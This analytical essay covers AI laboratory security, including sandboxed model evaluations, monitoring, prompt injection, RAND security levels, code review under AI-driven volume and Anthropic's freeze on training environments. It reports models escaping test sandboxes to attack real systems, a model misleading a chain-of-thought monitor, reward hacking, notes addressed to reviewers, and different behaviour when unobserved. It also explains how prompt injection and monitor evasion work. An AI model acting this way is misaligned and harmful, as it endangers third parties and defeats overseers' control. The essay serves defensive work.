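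If the link is real, checking training tasks takes fewer resources than many other ways to improve a model's behaviour, though it can still set training back. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. The checks also depend on people acting on the results. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use.

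### Preparing a test

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and says it follows them too. These practices and the changes at OpenAI and AISI together make a reasonable procedure for any developer.

By default, the sandbox should have no internet access. Its only outside connection should go to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox. Any shared service that agents can reach, such as a package store, is part of the boundary and needs the same protection. These restrictions make tests less realistic, and researchers have to load tools in advance. Anyone who wants an exception should have to justify it for that particular test, as AISI now requires, because otherwise exceptions become the default.

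Someone has to verify the isolation before each evaluation, since environments change. A script can try to reach a few outside addresses from inside the sandbox and block the run if any respond. Under Anthropic's practices, the model being tested also looks for a way out, with people watching closely and no internet connection, ideally inside a second sandbox. This takes much more staff time. It can also miss a flaw that appears only in the thousandth run, so Anthropic recommends doing it at length beforehand.

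The tasks must be solvable. A tester, or a program that replays a known solution, should complete each one by the intended route in the same environment the agents will use. This requirement would exclude some of the hardest tasks, which can reveal the most about a new model's limits. Testers who keep those tasks should at least give the agent a way to report that it is stuck and end the run. Testers should also check that no fictional company shares its name with a real domain. This check takes a minute and might have prevented the attacks by Opus 4.7 and by OpenAI's model at Irregular.

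Finally, the prompt should state the scope, including the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic recommends instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access". If such a claim is false, the model has a reason to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Stating the scope takes little effort and helps with a model that responds to questions of authorisation, as Opus 4.7 did, but it is not a reliable safeguard with a model like Mythos 5.

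### Watching the run

Monitoring has to be fast enough to prevent harm. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would have been fast enough for the Hugging Face break-in, which took days, but Mythos 5's package reached 15 systems in about an hour. Blocking first and investigating afterwards is safer. When a model aggressively probes its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, Anthropic's new classifier stops the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Some legitimate runs will end early, which is acceptable in a test.

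A monitor that relies on the model's reasoning can be misled by it. Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had disclosed in July, and its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the chain of thought afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. Monitors should therefore also see the network traffic and the written scope. An outbound connection from a sealed sandbox is a reason to stop the run, regardless of what the model believes about the connection.

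During training, a model that loses reward whenever a monitor flags its actions may learn to evade the monitor. Anthropic modified the version of the monitor it uses in RL environments to avoid encouraging this.

### When another organisation runs the test

Either Anthropic or Irregular could have found the open connection by checking the environment or reading the logs, but neither did. When two organisations share a job like this, each can easily assume the other has done it. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected the network logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. A developer should know before a test begins whether the logs will be collected and who will review them.

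The simplest arrangement is for the developer to name one of its employees as the owner of each outside test. The partner runs the isolation check, and the test cannot start until the owner has seen the result. The owner also needs live access to the partner's logs, the power to stop the run at any hour, and a list of whom to notify if something gets out. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees with its testing partners on scope, monitoring, stop conditions and notification.

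This takes perhaps a few hours of one person's time per test. It will fail if the owner lacks access to the test, or oversees so many tests that approval becomes a formality. Some independent evaluators may also object to a developer watching their work, since outside testing is valuable partly because the developer doesn't control it. The owner should therefore control only containment, leaving the choice of tasks and the publication of results to the evaluator.

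## What good practice cannot fix with present technology

Even if a developer limited access, checked every release and sealed its test networks, outsiders could still give its AI agents instructions through the text they read, and a leading intelligence service could probably still steal its model weights. Nobody can yet find every flaw in a large body of software, or tell from tests how a new model will behave in every situation.

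### Instructions hidden in data

In a prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions in material a model reads, and the model follows them. For example, a customer asks an agent to summarise her emails, and one of them contains an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger. The sender doesn't have to break into anything.

The weakness comes from how language models take in text. The developer's rules, the user's request and the email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and the model generates its output from all of it. Developers add markers to show which part came from whom, and train the model to follow instructions in some parts and treat others as information. This training only makes the right behaviour more likely, because no separate mechanism stops words in the email from working as an instruction.

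Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into web forms. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never have such a fix, because language models have no boundary between commands and other text. OpenAI wrote that month, in a description of its Atlas browser agent's defences, that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to disappear completely.

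Tests against adaptive attackers, who study a defence and adjust to it, support this pessimism. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Developers tend to test against fixed collections of known attacks, which are a poor guide to how a defence will perform against someone who can keep trying.

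Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, a single attempt worked about one time in twenty, while attackers with ten attempts succeeded about a third of the time. This is roughly in line with the 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one of ten attempts would succeed if the attempts were independent. Newer models are probably harder to fool, but at 0.5% per attempt, an attacker would still have a 50% chance of succeeding within about 140 attempts.

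The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes reliable detection of such material as an open research problem and the best available defences as insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Under the draft, all outside data would stay in a separate staging area until both software and a person had checked it.

There is an economic argument that the danger is smaller than these tests imply. A security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes Anthropic's assessment of the risk that someone might hijack agents exempt from its safeguard classifiers for work related to biological weapons. Anyone who could hijack agents reliably would already have a strong financial motive to run ordinary work on them for free, and no one seems to have done so on a significant scale. This is decent evidence against a large, steady hijacking operation, but much weaker evidence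 against a thief who needs to fool one agent once, since the victim might never notice.

### What restricting an agent costs

An injection can use only the access the agent already has, so good practice can limit the damage even when the injection succeeds. An injection can leak private data only if the agent reads text from outsiders, has access to the data, and can send it out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the leak.

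Each restriction removes something useful. An agent that reads nothing from outsiders can't summarise incoming mail, and one without access to private data can't tell customers where their orders are. An agent that can't send anything can still draft replies, but a person has to approve them. At 30 seconds each, approving an assistant's 60 replies a day takes half an hour. Approving a coding agent's 500 outside requests a day would take more than four hours, and the person would soon stop reading the requests.

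In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) measured how many tasks an agent can still complete under a more careful design, called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break the security policy. The system completed 77% of a standard set of office tasks, such as handling email and making payments, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date.

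Many businesses could reasonably accept a loss of seven points. For an agent with access it doesn't need, practice is the binding constraint, because removing that access takes little effort and nobody knows how to make the model immune. Technology limits products that need all three abilities, such as a browser agent that reads any website while logged in to its user's accounts.

### What SL4 and SL5 add

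RAND designed its fourth and fifth security levels (SL4 and SL5) to defend against state attackers. Some of the measures these levels add to SL3 are already known practice. For example, *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists "binary allowlisting", which lets computers run only approved programs, as an SL4 measure that Anthropic had in place by February 2026.

Meeting SL5 would require a company to work very differently. The draft standard, which a non-profit task force wrote with help from the laboratories' security staff, puts model development on an air-gapped network, with no connection to outside networks. Small "weight enclaves" within that network would hold the most sensitive models and run only tested and signed code. Each enclave would have to fit in one facility, and its outgoing connection would be physically too slow to extract the weights, even if every other defence failed. Larger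 transfers would travel on encrypted disks. The task force acknowledges that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible.

| Added measure | Level | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Run only approved programs | SL4 | Known practice |
| Enforce outbound limits in hardware | SL4 | New equipment at the network boundary |
| Require two people for critical operations on the most sensitive models | SL5 | Known practice |
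| Air-gap model development | SL5 | Known methods, new facilities and slower research |
| Shield buildings and server racks | SL5 | Methods governments already use, with years of planning and construction |
| Protect weights inside the chips that process them | SL5 | New hardware, years away |
| Vet staff almost as governments do | SL5 | Large programmes, and perhaps new legal powers |
| Reliably screen outside data for attacks | SL5 | A research breakthrough |

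The clearest technological gap is in chips. SL5 calls for accelerators, the processors that train and run models, to keep weights secret even when an attacker controls the computer around them or has physical access. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and manufacturers do not design commercial products to resist physical attack. Current designs also do not prevent someone from extracting data by combining operations that are each allowed. A laboratory can influence a chip only while its maker is designing it, so it has to request these protections years in advance.

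Existing data-centre standards also fit AI poorly. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that, outside classified sites, they rarely require enough protection against emanations, the stray signals equipment gives off. Monitoring tools that work in an ordinary office network may not handle the volume of data in an AI cluster. Shutting down a cluster to contain an intruder wastes expensive computing time.

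The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. IFP's proposal warns that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states, and estimates that building such facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. It suggests starting with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them.

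Even then, commercial use would be a problem. RAND assumed that frontier models usually have to be available online, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. The SL5 draft is mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own research, where the most valuable work happens inside the company. If that laboratory also sold access to the same model, a thief could try to steal the copy that serves customers. This is a practical concern because Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which is limited to invited customers.

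### Where the laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Free Press Journal, 2026). *Closing the AI Security Gap* had earlier put frontier companies at roughly SL3.

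These ratings agree with one another, but they depend on two unnamed people, one named expert and one essay. A single score can also hide differences within a company, which may protect its weights much better than its business software. A low rating does not show that a theft occurred, and the Israeli news site Ynet notes that the newspaper presented no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

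*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company's protections cover criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown flaws. That admission is more credible because it goes against the company's interest. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of protecting against these attackers.

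Anthropic's exclusion of insiders matters because RAND expects an SL3 system to thwart insiders as well as criminals. In 2025, Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. These employees are the best placed to steal the weights. If that definition still applies, Anthropic is leaving out part of what SL3 covers, which could explain a rating slightly below SL3.

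The same summary lists ten controls on the weights, including approval by two people, hardware security keys, hourly sign-in for powerful cloud accounts, and rules that reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations. All ten are established measures, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. An outsider can't tell whether the caveats describe small exceptions or large gaps.

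Much of SL3 is therefore known work that remains unfinished. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about research insights. They think developers could probably begin on the third level now, with measures such as formal data classification and separated networks, and still be recognisable as companies. More detailed guidance is also coming. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* had criticised the lack of a standard specifically for AI data centres. In July, NIST (2026), the American standards agency, scheduled workshop talks on a RAND "SL3 Standard" and the SL5 draft. It released its own draft analysis soon afterwards, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

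This is a good reply to anyone who uses the state threat as a reason to neglect ordinary controls, but it doesn't show that practice is the binding constraint on security against states. A company that completes SL3 will be much safer from criminals and insiders, and will stop some state operations that rely on ordinary mistakes. But RAND never meant SL3 to stop a leading state group that is determined to get the weights.

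SL3 measures can reduce losses this year, while special buildings and chips take years to arrive and will be much less useful if careless access undermines them. A laboratory that expects to face states should order the slow items now and spend most of this year's security staff time on SL3. Security work can also slow development. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and strictly limited the use of its development computers, Ynet reports.

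Waiting may also make the problem harder. Anthropic expects to have more places to defend as it adds computing from suppliers whose security varies. It also thinks that blocking other routes, for instance by checking customers more strictly, makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive. Hausmann and colleagues described this kind of side effect in economics, where a sensible fix for one problem makes another worse.

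Encryption is a further uncertainty. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), the US National Security Agency warned in early December that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threaten encryption, although American officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Switching to newer encryption methods is a matter of practice, but it cannot protect traffic that a spy has already recorded and can decrypt later.

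### Flaws nobody has found yet

Good configuration offers limited protection against a flaw that nobody knows about, as OpenAI discovered when its agents escaped through Artifactory. AI is also making flaws easier to exploit. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between discovering a vulnerability and confirming a working exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A company that installs security fixes once a month used to be ahead of many attackers, but it could now be exposed for almost the whole month.

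Exploits are only part of how AI helps attackers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) argues that AI helps them more by speeding up every stage of an intrusion and letting them cover more targets with fewer resources. An exposed password that an attacker might once have overlooked is therefore more dangerous now.

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues in *The Defender’s Window* that the same capability may favour defenders. Attackers' tools will find old bugs and forgotten permissions, but defenders can use similar tools first if they move quickly and get the fundamentals right. OpenAI began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders for this reason. Brockman thinks defenders have little time because freely downloadable models are only a few months behind.

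Brockman's own example is his personal website, where an OpenAI model found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. They included an insecure version of a code library, an unencrypted connection and missing protection against forged emails. Brockman concedes that many of the issues probably weren't exploitable by themselves. A simple website is also an easy case, because a failed repair would do little harm. A bank or a laboratory would need to test each change against systems that other people depend on.

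IFP is more pessimistic because attackers can use a new tool immediately, while defenders often have to evaluate it, get approval and coordinate before they deploy it on important systems. Brockman, whose company sells tools of the kind he recommends, anticipates part of this objection. He wants agents to help fix flaws as well as find them, so that staff don't just receive a longer list of flaws to fix.

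To see why finishing the repairs matters, suppose a system has 100 flaws that current models can find, and each independently gives an attacker a 5% chance of getting in.

| Flaws left | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 1 | 5% |

In this invented example, the first 80 repairs lower the risk by 35 points and the next 15 lower it by 42. A team that finds every flaw but fixes only the easy ones therefore reduces risk less than it would hope. The calculation also assumes that any one flaw is enough to compromise the system, and Brockman rightly recommends designs in which several independent controls must fail together.

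If he is right, better technology makes practice more important, because the advantage goes to whoever can ship repairs fastest. His argument is persuasive about ordinary attackers and about systems a company can change itself, but less so about software that only a supplier can repair and about the strongest states. The SL5 draft assumes that those states have expertise years ahead of anything public, so a defender using this year's tools may not find a flaw first.

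### What a pre-release audit can miss

Developers also examine a model's behaviour before release, but this can fail to show how much harm a known tendency could lead to. Anthropic had already described milder forms of the faults that Mythos 5 displayed when it published a malicious package. Fable 5, for instance, called price-fixing unethical in a business test and then justified taking part in it. Anthropic admits that its audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's.

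One reason is that Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Anthropic has since added such a test, but it expects that other gaps in its tests remain. It considers building tests that represent real use an open research problem.

Rare behaviour is hard to catch even when the tests are realistic. Attacks on real organisations occurred in about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic first reviewed. An audit of 1,000 similar runs would have had about a 4% chance of including even one attack. If all 1,000 runs were clean, that would rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, or 300 in 100,000 runs, at the 95% confidence level.

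Another difficulty is making tests realistic. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident for its newer models, the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the test can't establish what they would do on a real network. Asking the model doesn't settle the question either, because Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

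In August, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. It is worrying that real incidents, rather than the company's own audits, prompted the change.

Good practice can reduce how much a developer relies on audits. Anthropic replayed its three main incidents and found that the cyber classifiers that ship with Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that check autonomous actions in Claude Code would have blocked two. These safeguards are technology, but the developer decides where to run them. Until audits improve, a clean audit result is a poor reason to give a model more access or to switch off a safeguard.

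### Which constraint binds for whom

Whether practice is the binding constraint depends on the attacker and the asset. Against criminals, fully implementing known controls is the best use of effort for almost everything except deployed agents. Prompt injection gives even an amateur a way into those agents, and better practice can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. Practice is also the binding constraint against insiders, although no control removes all the risk from an employee who can remember what he reads.

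Known controls and stronger isolation both matter for protecting model weights against standard state operations. Against a state's top-priority operations, technology is the binding constraint on protecting weights, and developers can't yet buy most of the technology they would need. Better hardware does little to protect insights, which leak through people and documents. A model acting outside its task resembles an insider when it can reach files it doesn't need, but its own behaviour is also part of the problem, both in tests and in deployment.

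The entries below are judgements, and those for states are the least certain. "Both" means that fixing either side alone would leave much of the risk in place.

| Attacker | Weights | Research insights | Source code and customer data | Test and training systems | Deployed agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur or professional opportunist | Practice | Practice | Practice | Practice | Both |
| Crime syndicate | Practice | Practice | Practice | Practice | Both |
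| Insider | Practice | Practice | Practice | Practice | Practice |
| State, standard operation | Both | Practice | Practice | Both | Both |
| State, top-priority operation | Technology | Both | Both | Technology | Both |
| Model acting outside its task | Practice | Practice | Practice | Both | Both |

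## Fitting security review into a rapid release cycle

Where practice is the binding constraint, the remedy often requires someone to review a change before it takes effect. Reviewers are already busy, and AI coding tools now let their colleagues write changes faster than anyone can read them. A company that reviews every change with equal care will fall behind. To keep up without approving changes unread, which would defeat the purpose of review, it can have people review the changes that could do the most damage and leave the rest to software, which will miss some flaws.

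### When changes arrive faster than people can read them

Suppose a team can review 50 changes a day and receives 40. The simplest formula from queueing theory assumes that changes arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to review. It gives the average time from submission to decision:

time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals) = 1 / (50 − 40) = 0.1 working day per change

At 40 arrivals a day, a change takes 0.1 day to get through review, or about 48 minutes of an eight-hour day. At 45 arrivals the time doubles to 0.2 day, and at 49 it reaches a full day, so delays become long well before the team stops keeping up. At 50 or more, the formula no longer applies because the backlog grows without limit. If AI coding tools multiply arrivals by 2.09, to 83.6 a day, the team falls behind by 33.6 changes a day, and 672 changes are waiting after 20 working days.

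*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured that 2.09-fold rise at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, and the company did not limit spending on AI tools. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to estimate what would have happened anyway.

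Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, though AI probably caused only part of it. In the main estimate, AI increased output by a factor of 1.46, but this is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them.

Across the company, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of 1.5. At those rates, the hypothetical team would receive 124 changes a day and be able to review 75, so its backlog would grow by 49 changes a day even with 50% more reviewers.

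The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. People also looked less closely. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but the number of changes they approved without comment roughly doubled.

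He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The proportion of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. This is reassuring about ordinary bugs but weak evidence about security, because a product with a security flaw often still works perfectly. Lovable's permission mistake, for example, went unrepaired for 76 days. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

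Other companies seem to have kept reviewing and accepted the delay, whereas the company in the first study kept shipping and reviewed less. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* gives a second-hand account of a study of more than 700 software companies by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard. After the companies introduced coding agents, merge requests (another name for pull requests) rose by 23%, but the average time to merge one rose by 49%. The share of requests in which reviewers demanded changes nearly doubled, and releases did not increase by a statistically significant amount. An overloaded team that makes no decision about review will probably end up accepting delays or reviewing less by accident.

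### Whether frequent release reduces stability

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, has repeatedly found that speed and stability are not trade-offs, and that the best teams do well on both. It measures how fast teams deliver changes and how often those changes go wrong, for example by counting unplanned releases made because of an incident. DORA has long argued against asking for fewer releases, which a security team with a growing backlog may want to do.

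These are correlations, so they don't establish that releasing more often makes software more stable. Teams with good tests can release often, and the tests may also make their software more stable. It is still plausible that frequent releases help, because each one contains fewer changes, so a faulty change is easier to find and withdraw.

*DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, notes that the relationship between AI adoption and throughput had turned from negative to positive over the year, but AI adoption still went with greater instability. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the finding as higher throughput, often with less stability where a team's foundations are weak. Google, which runs DORA, sells AI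 coding tools, so the finding about instability goes against its commercial interest.

The programme's most recent report, on the return from investing in AI, still defines high performance as high throughput with low instability (DORA (2026)). It also includes an "instability tax" in the costs of adoption. Its sample calculation assumes that the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6%, and the extra downtime costs $344,000, as InfoQ (2026) reports. Releasing more often would add to the number of failures. If a team went from 100 releases a month to 209 and its failure rate also rose from 5% to 6%, its monthly failures would go from 5 to about 12.5. The people who repair these failures often review new changes too.

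The latest research therefore gives a company little reason to limit how often it releases, and good reason to strengthen its tests before AI multiplies the number of changes. Fewer releases would also delay security fixes, which is dangerous when attackers can have a working exploit within hours. DORA's measures cover failures that a team notices, so a company could score very well even with an archive of its source code open to the public, because that causes no downtime.

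### Grading each change by what it could expose

Companies already review some changes less closely than others, but they don't always choose the right ones. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written jointly by a human and an AI received no explicit review before being closed. Among these, changes from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than changes from core members, though one would expect the reverse.

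*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open repositories at 224 organisations that work on AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. Public repositories may differ from the private ones that hold a company's most valuable code, but a developer looking for unread changes should start with those from fleet operators.

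A better rule is to grade a change by the worst thing it could expose. It is high-risk if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- Could it alter who or what can reach model weights, customer data or secret keys?
- Could it give a model under test or in training a new connection or permission?
- Does it touch the release pipeline, a default setting or the checks themselves?
- Would the damage be impossible to undo, as when it publishes something?

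Software can answer most of these questions in seconds by checking which files and systems a change touches. Authors should be able to raise the grade of their own change but not lower it. The number of lines changed is a poor guide to risk, since the Claude Code leak may have been caused by one missing line in a settings file.

Grading saves more reviewer time than any other step, and every later step depends on it, so its mistakes are serious. Lovable's engineers were merging two permission systems, which a hurried colleague could easily have graded as tidying up. When the right grade is unclear, the software should assign the higher one. Because changes are graded one at a time, grading will also miss the gradual widening of permissions that Carlucci and colleagues described. Someone should review the permissions as a whole every month or so, however harmless each change looked.

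### Examining the design first

A problem in a high-risk feature takes the least effort to address if it is found before anyone writes the code. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, a NIST draft by Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), calls this "shifting left" and says that the earlier a company deals with security, the less effort it needs for the same protection.

A design review can be short. The engineer describes what the feature will hold, who should be able to reach it, what it connects to and what happens if a user forgets a step. A colleague with security experience then looks for ways to abuse it. Someone asking how a stranger might find an app could have noticed the problem with Grok Build's discoverable addresses in an hour. The code behind them could have been flawless, so a reviewer reading it line by line would have had little reason to object.

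A design review saves rework, but it can't catch code that departs from the design. It also comes too late if an engineer uses a coding agent to build a working prototype in a morning and colleagues start using it before the review. A sensible compromise is to let people build prototypes freely with invented data but require a design review before a prototype uses real data or connects to other systems.

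Approval of a design should expire when the facts behind it change. AISI, for example, kept relying on a judgement about internet access that it had made for earlier models. Booth and colleagues count outdated risk analysis as a kind of vulnerability, along with bad settings and mistaken assumptions about what to trust.

### Automatic checks that can block a merge

Every change, whatever its grade, should pass automatic checks before it is merged. Useful ones include a test that logs in as one customer and tries to read another's data, a search for passwords and keys in the code, and a check that flags any new route out of a sandbox. The packaging checks described earlier run just before publication. Warnings are easy to ignore under a deadline, so the important checks must be able to block the merge.

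These checks take minutes of computer time and give the same result whenever they run. They miss whatever nobody thought to test, so each incident should lead to a new check. They also block some harmless changes. If engineers get several false alarms a week, they will look for ways around the check, so someone has to be responsible for each check and fix it when it is wrong.

AI reviewers can catch flaws that no fixed test would find. Help Net Security's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026) reports on a survey by JetBrains, which sells programming tools. Nearly half of the organisations used AI for some task around their build and release pipelines, but only 8% ran AI-powered steps directly within a build or test. Some caution makes sense, because a model may judge the same change differently on different days and an attacker can hide instructions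 to the reviewer in a code comment. An AI reviewer should therefore be able to block a high-risk change but not to approve one by itself.

Better automation does not guarantee faster delivery. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) analysed more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026. Confident Commit is the newsletter of CircleCI, which sells a service for such runs. The success rate of tests on teams' main code had recovered from a five-year low, but most teams were still not shipping faster. Daily activity on unfinished features had risen by 40% since the first quarter. Developers were starting more work than they could review and integrate, creating a backlog similar to the invented team's.

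### Sending only high-risk changes to people

With grading and automatic checks, the hypothetical team can handle its 83.6 changes a day. If 60% are low-risk and can merge once they pass the checks, people review the remaining 33.4. The average time in review then falls to 1 / (50 − 33.4) = 0.06 working day, or about 29 minutes, which is shorter than before the team had AI tools.

Some flaws will get through. About 50.2 changes a day skip human review. If 0.5% of them have a serious flaw and the checks catch 80% of those, the team releases

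50.2 × 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.05 serious flaws a day,

or one about every 20 working days. Checks that catch 95% would stretch this to one about every 80 days, while coding tools that make twice as many serious mistakes would shorten it to ten.

Human review of every change could easily be worse than letting through one flaw a month, alarming as that rate sounds. If the team sent all 83.6 changes to people, who kept up by approving half of them unread and caught every flaw in the rest, one serious flaw would get through about every five days. The grading also limits the damage, because if it works, a flaw in a low-risk change can't reach the weights or customer data.

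The estimated capacity of 50 reviews a day may be too high, because high-risk changes are likely to take longer to review than average ones. If they take 50% longer, the team can review only 33.3 a day, slightly fewer than the 33.4 that arrive, and the backlog starts growing again. A manager should therefore measure how long high-risk reviews take before promising that the plan will work. If capacity is too low, the company can train more reviewers or limit how many unfinished changes each author may have open. A limit annoys productive engineers but makes them finish work before starting more.

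He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review and to monitor which code people no longer read. This monitoring is easy to neglect because nobody complains when part of the code goes unread for a year.

### Anthropic's freeze on training environments

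Automatic checks can also overload people if a person has to judge every alarm. This happened at Anthropic with RL environments, the automatically scored tasks its models train on. A flawed environment is like a flawed code change, except that it affects how the next model behaves.

Anthropic had been building monitoring tools since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose reward hacking it noticed only late in training. The tools began as a handful of classifiers and grew into an automated review of every environment before and during training runs. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than this system could vet them, and a person had to decide what to do about each one it flagged. Exploitable and misconfigured environments were accumulating faster than staff could filter or repair them.

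Anthropic had a warning in February, when it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the task didn't mention one. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic then found that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs, which can teach a model to hide its real reasoning. It traced the accident to several misconfigurations and found other problems in code that had grown messy over time.

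In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software, which now requires every environment and reward to follow an agreed specification, while the people who had built the environments tested and fixed them. The company also rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass certification again before returning to training. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

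A freeze is a drastic way to clear a queue. In the earlier example, halting new changes would let the team work through its 672 waiting changes in about 13 days, but the backlog would start growing again as soon as the halt ended. Anthropic's freeze was more useful because the company changed the process during it. But it also meant a month without new or improved training tasks, while competitors were releasing models every few weeks. Vetting each environment properly as it arrived would probably have set the company back less, though this is hard to see when each delay looks worse than going ahead.

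Even after the rebuild, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer. This may be hard to avoid when many flags are false. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and the monitor flags 90 of those but also 10% of the 900 sound ones. Reviewers then see 180 flags, half of them false. If they come to expect false alarms and wrongly dismiss one correct flag in five, 18 flawed environments go back into training, compared with the ten the monitor missed. In this example, improving the monitor's detection rate would help less than improving reviewers' decisions about its flags.

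Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with the environments' owners to make its systems more precise. Requiring a written reason for each dismissal and having a second person recheck a random sample would also help. Rechecking one dismissal in ten takes little time and gives the company an estimate of how often its reviewers are wrong.

### Setting release conditions in advance

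Before work on a release begins, the people responsible should write down the conditions for shipping it. For ordinary software, these could be that no high-risk change is awaiting review, all blocking checks have passed, and a named person can withdraw the release at any hour. Anthropic did something similar when it moved product engineers to security work. It set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to product work, and most teams had met them by early summer.

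Writing down the conditions for release beforehand avoids an argument on launch day, when people are tired and want to ship. The conditions can't cover a danger that nobody foresaw, and a manager can still overrule them.

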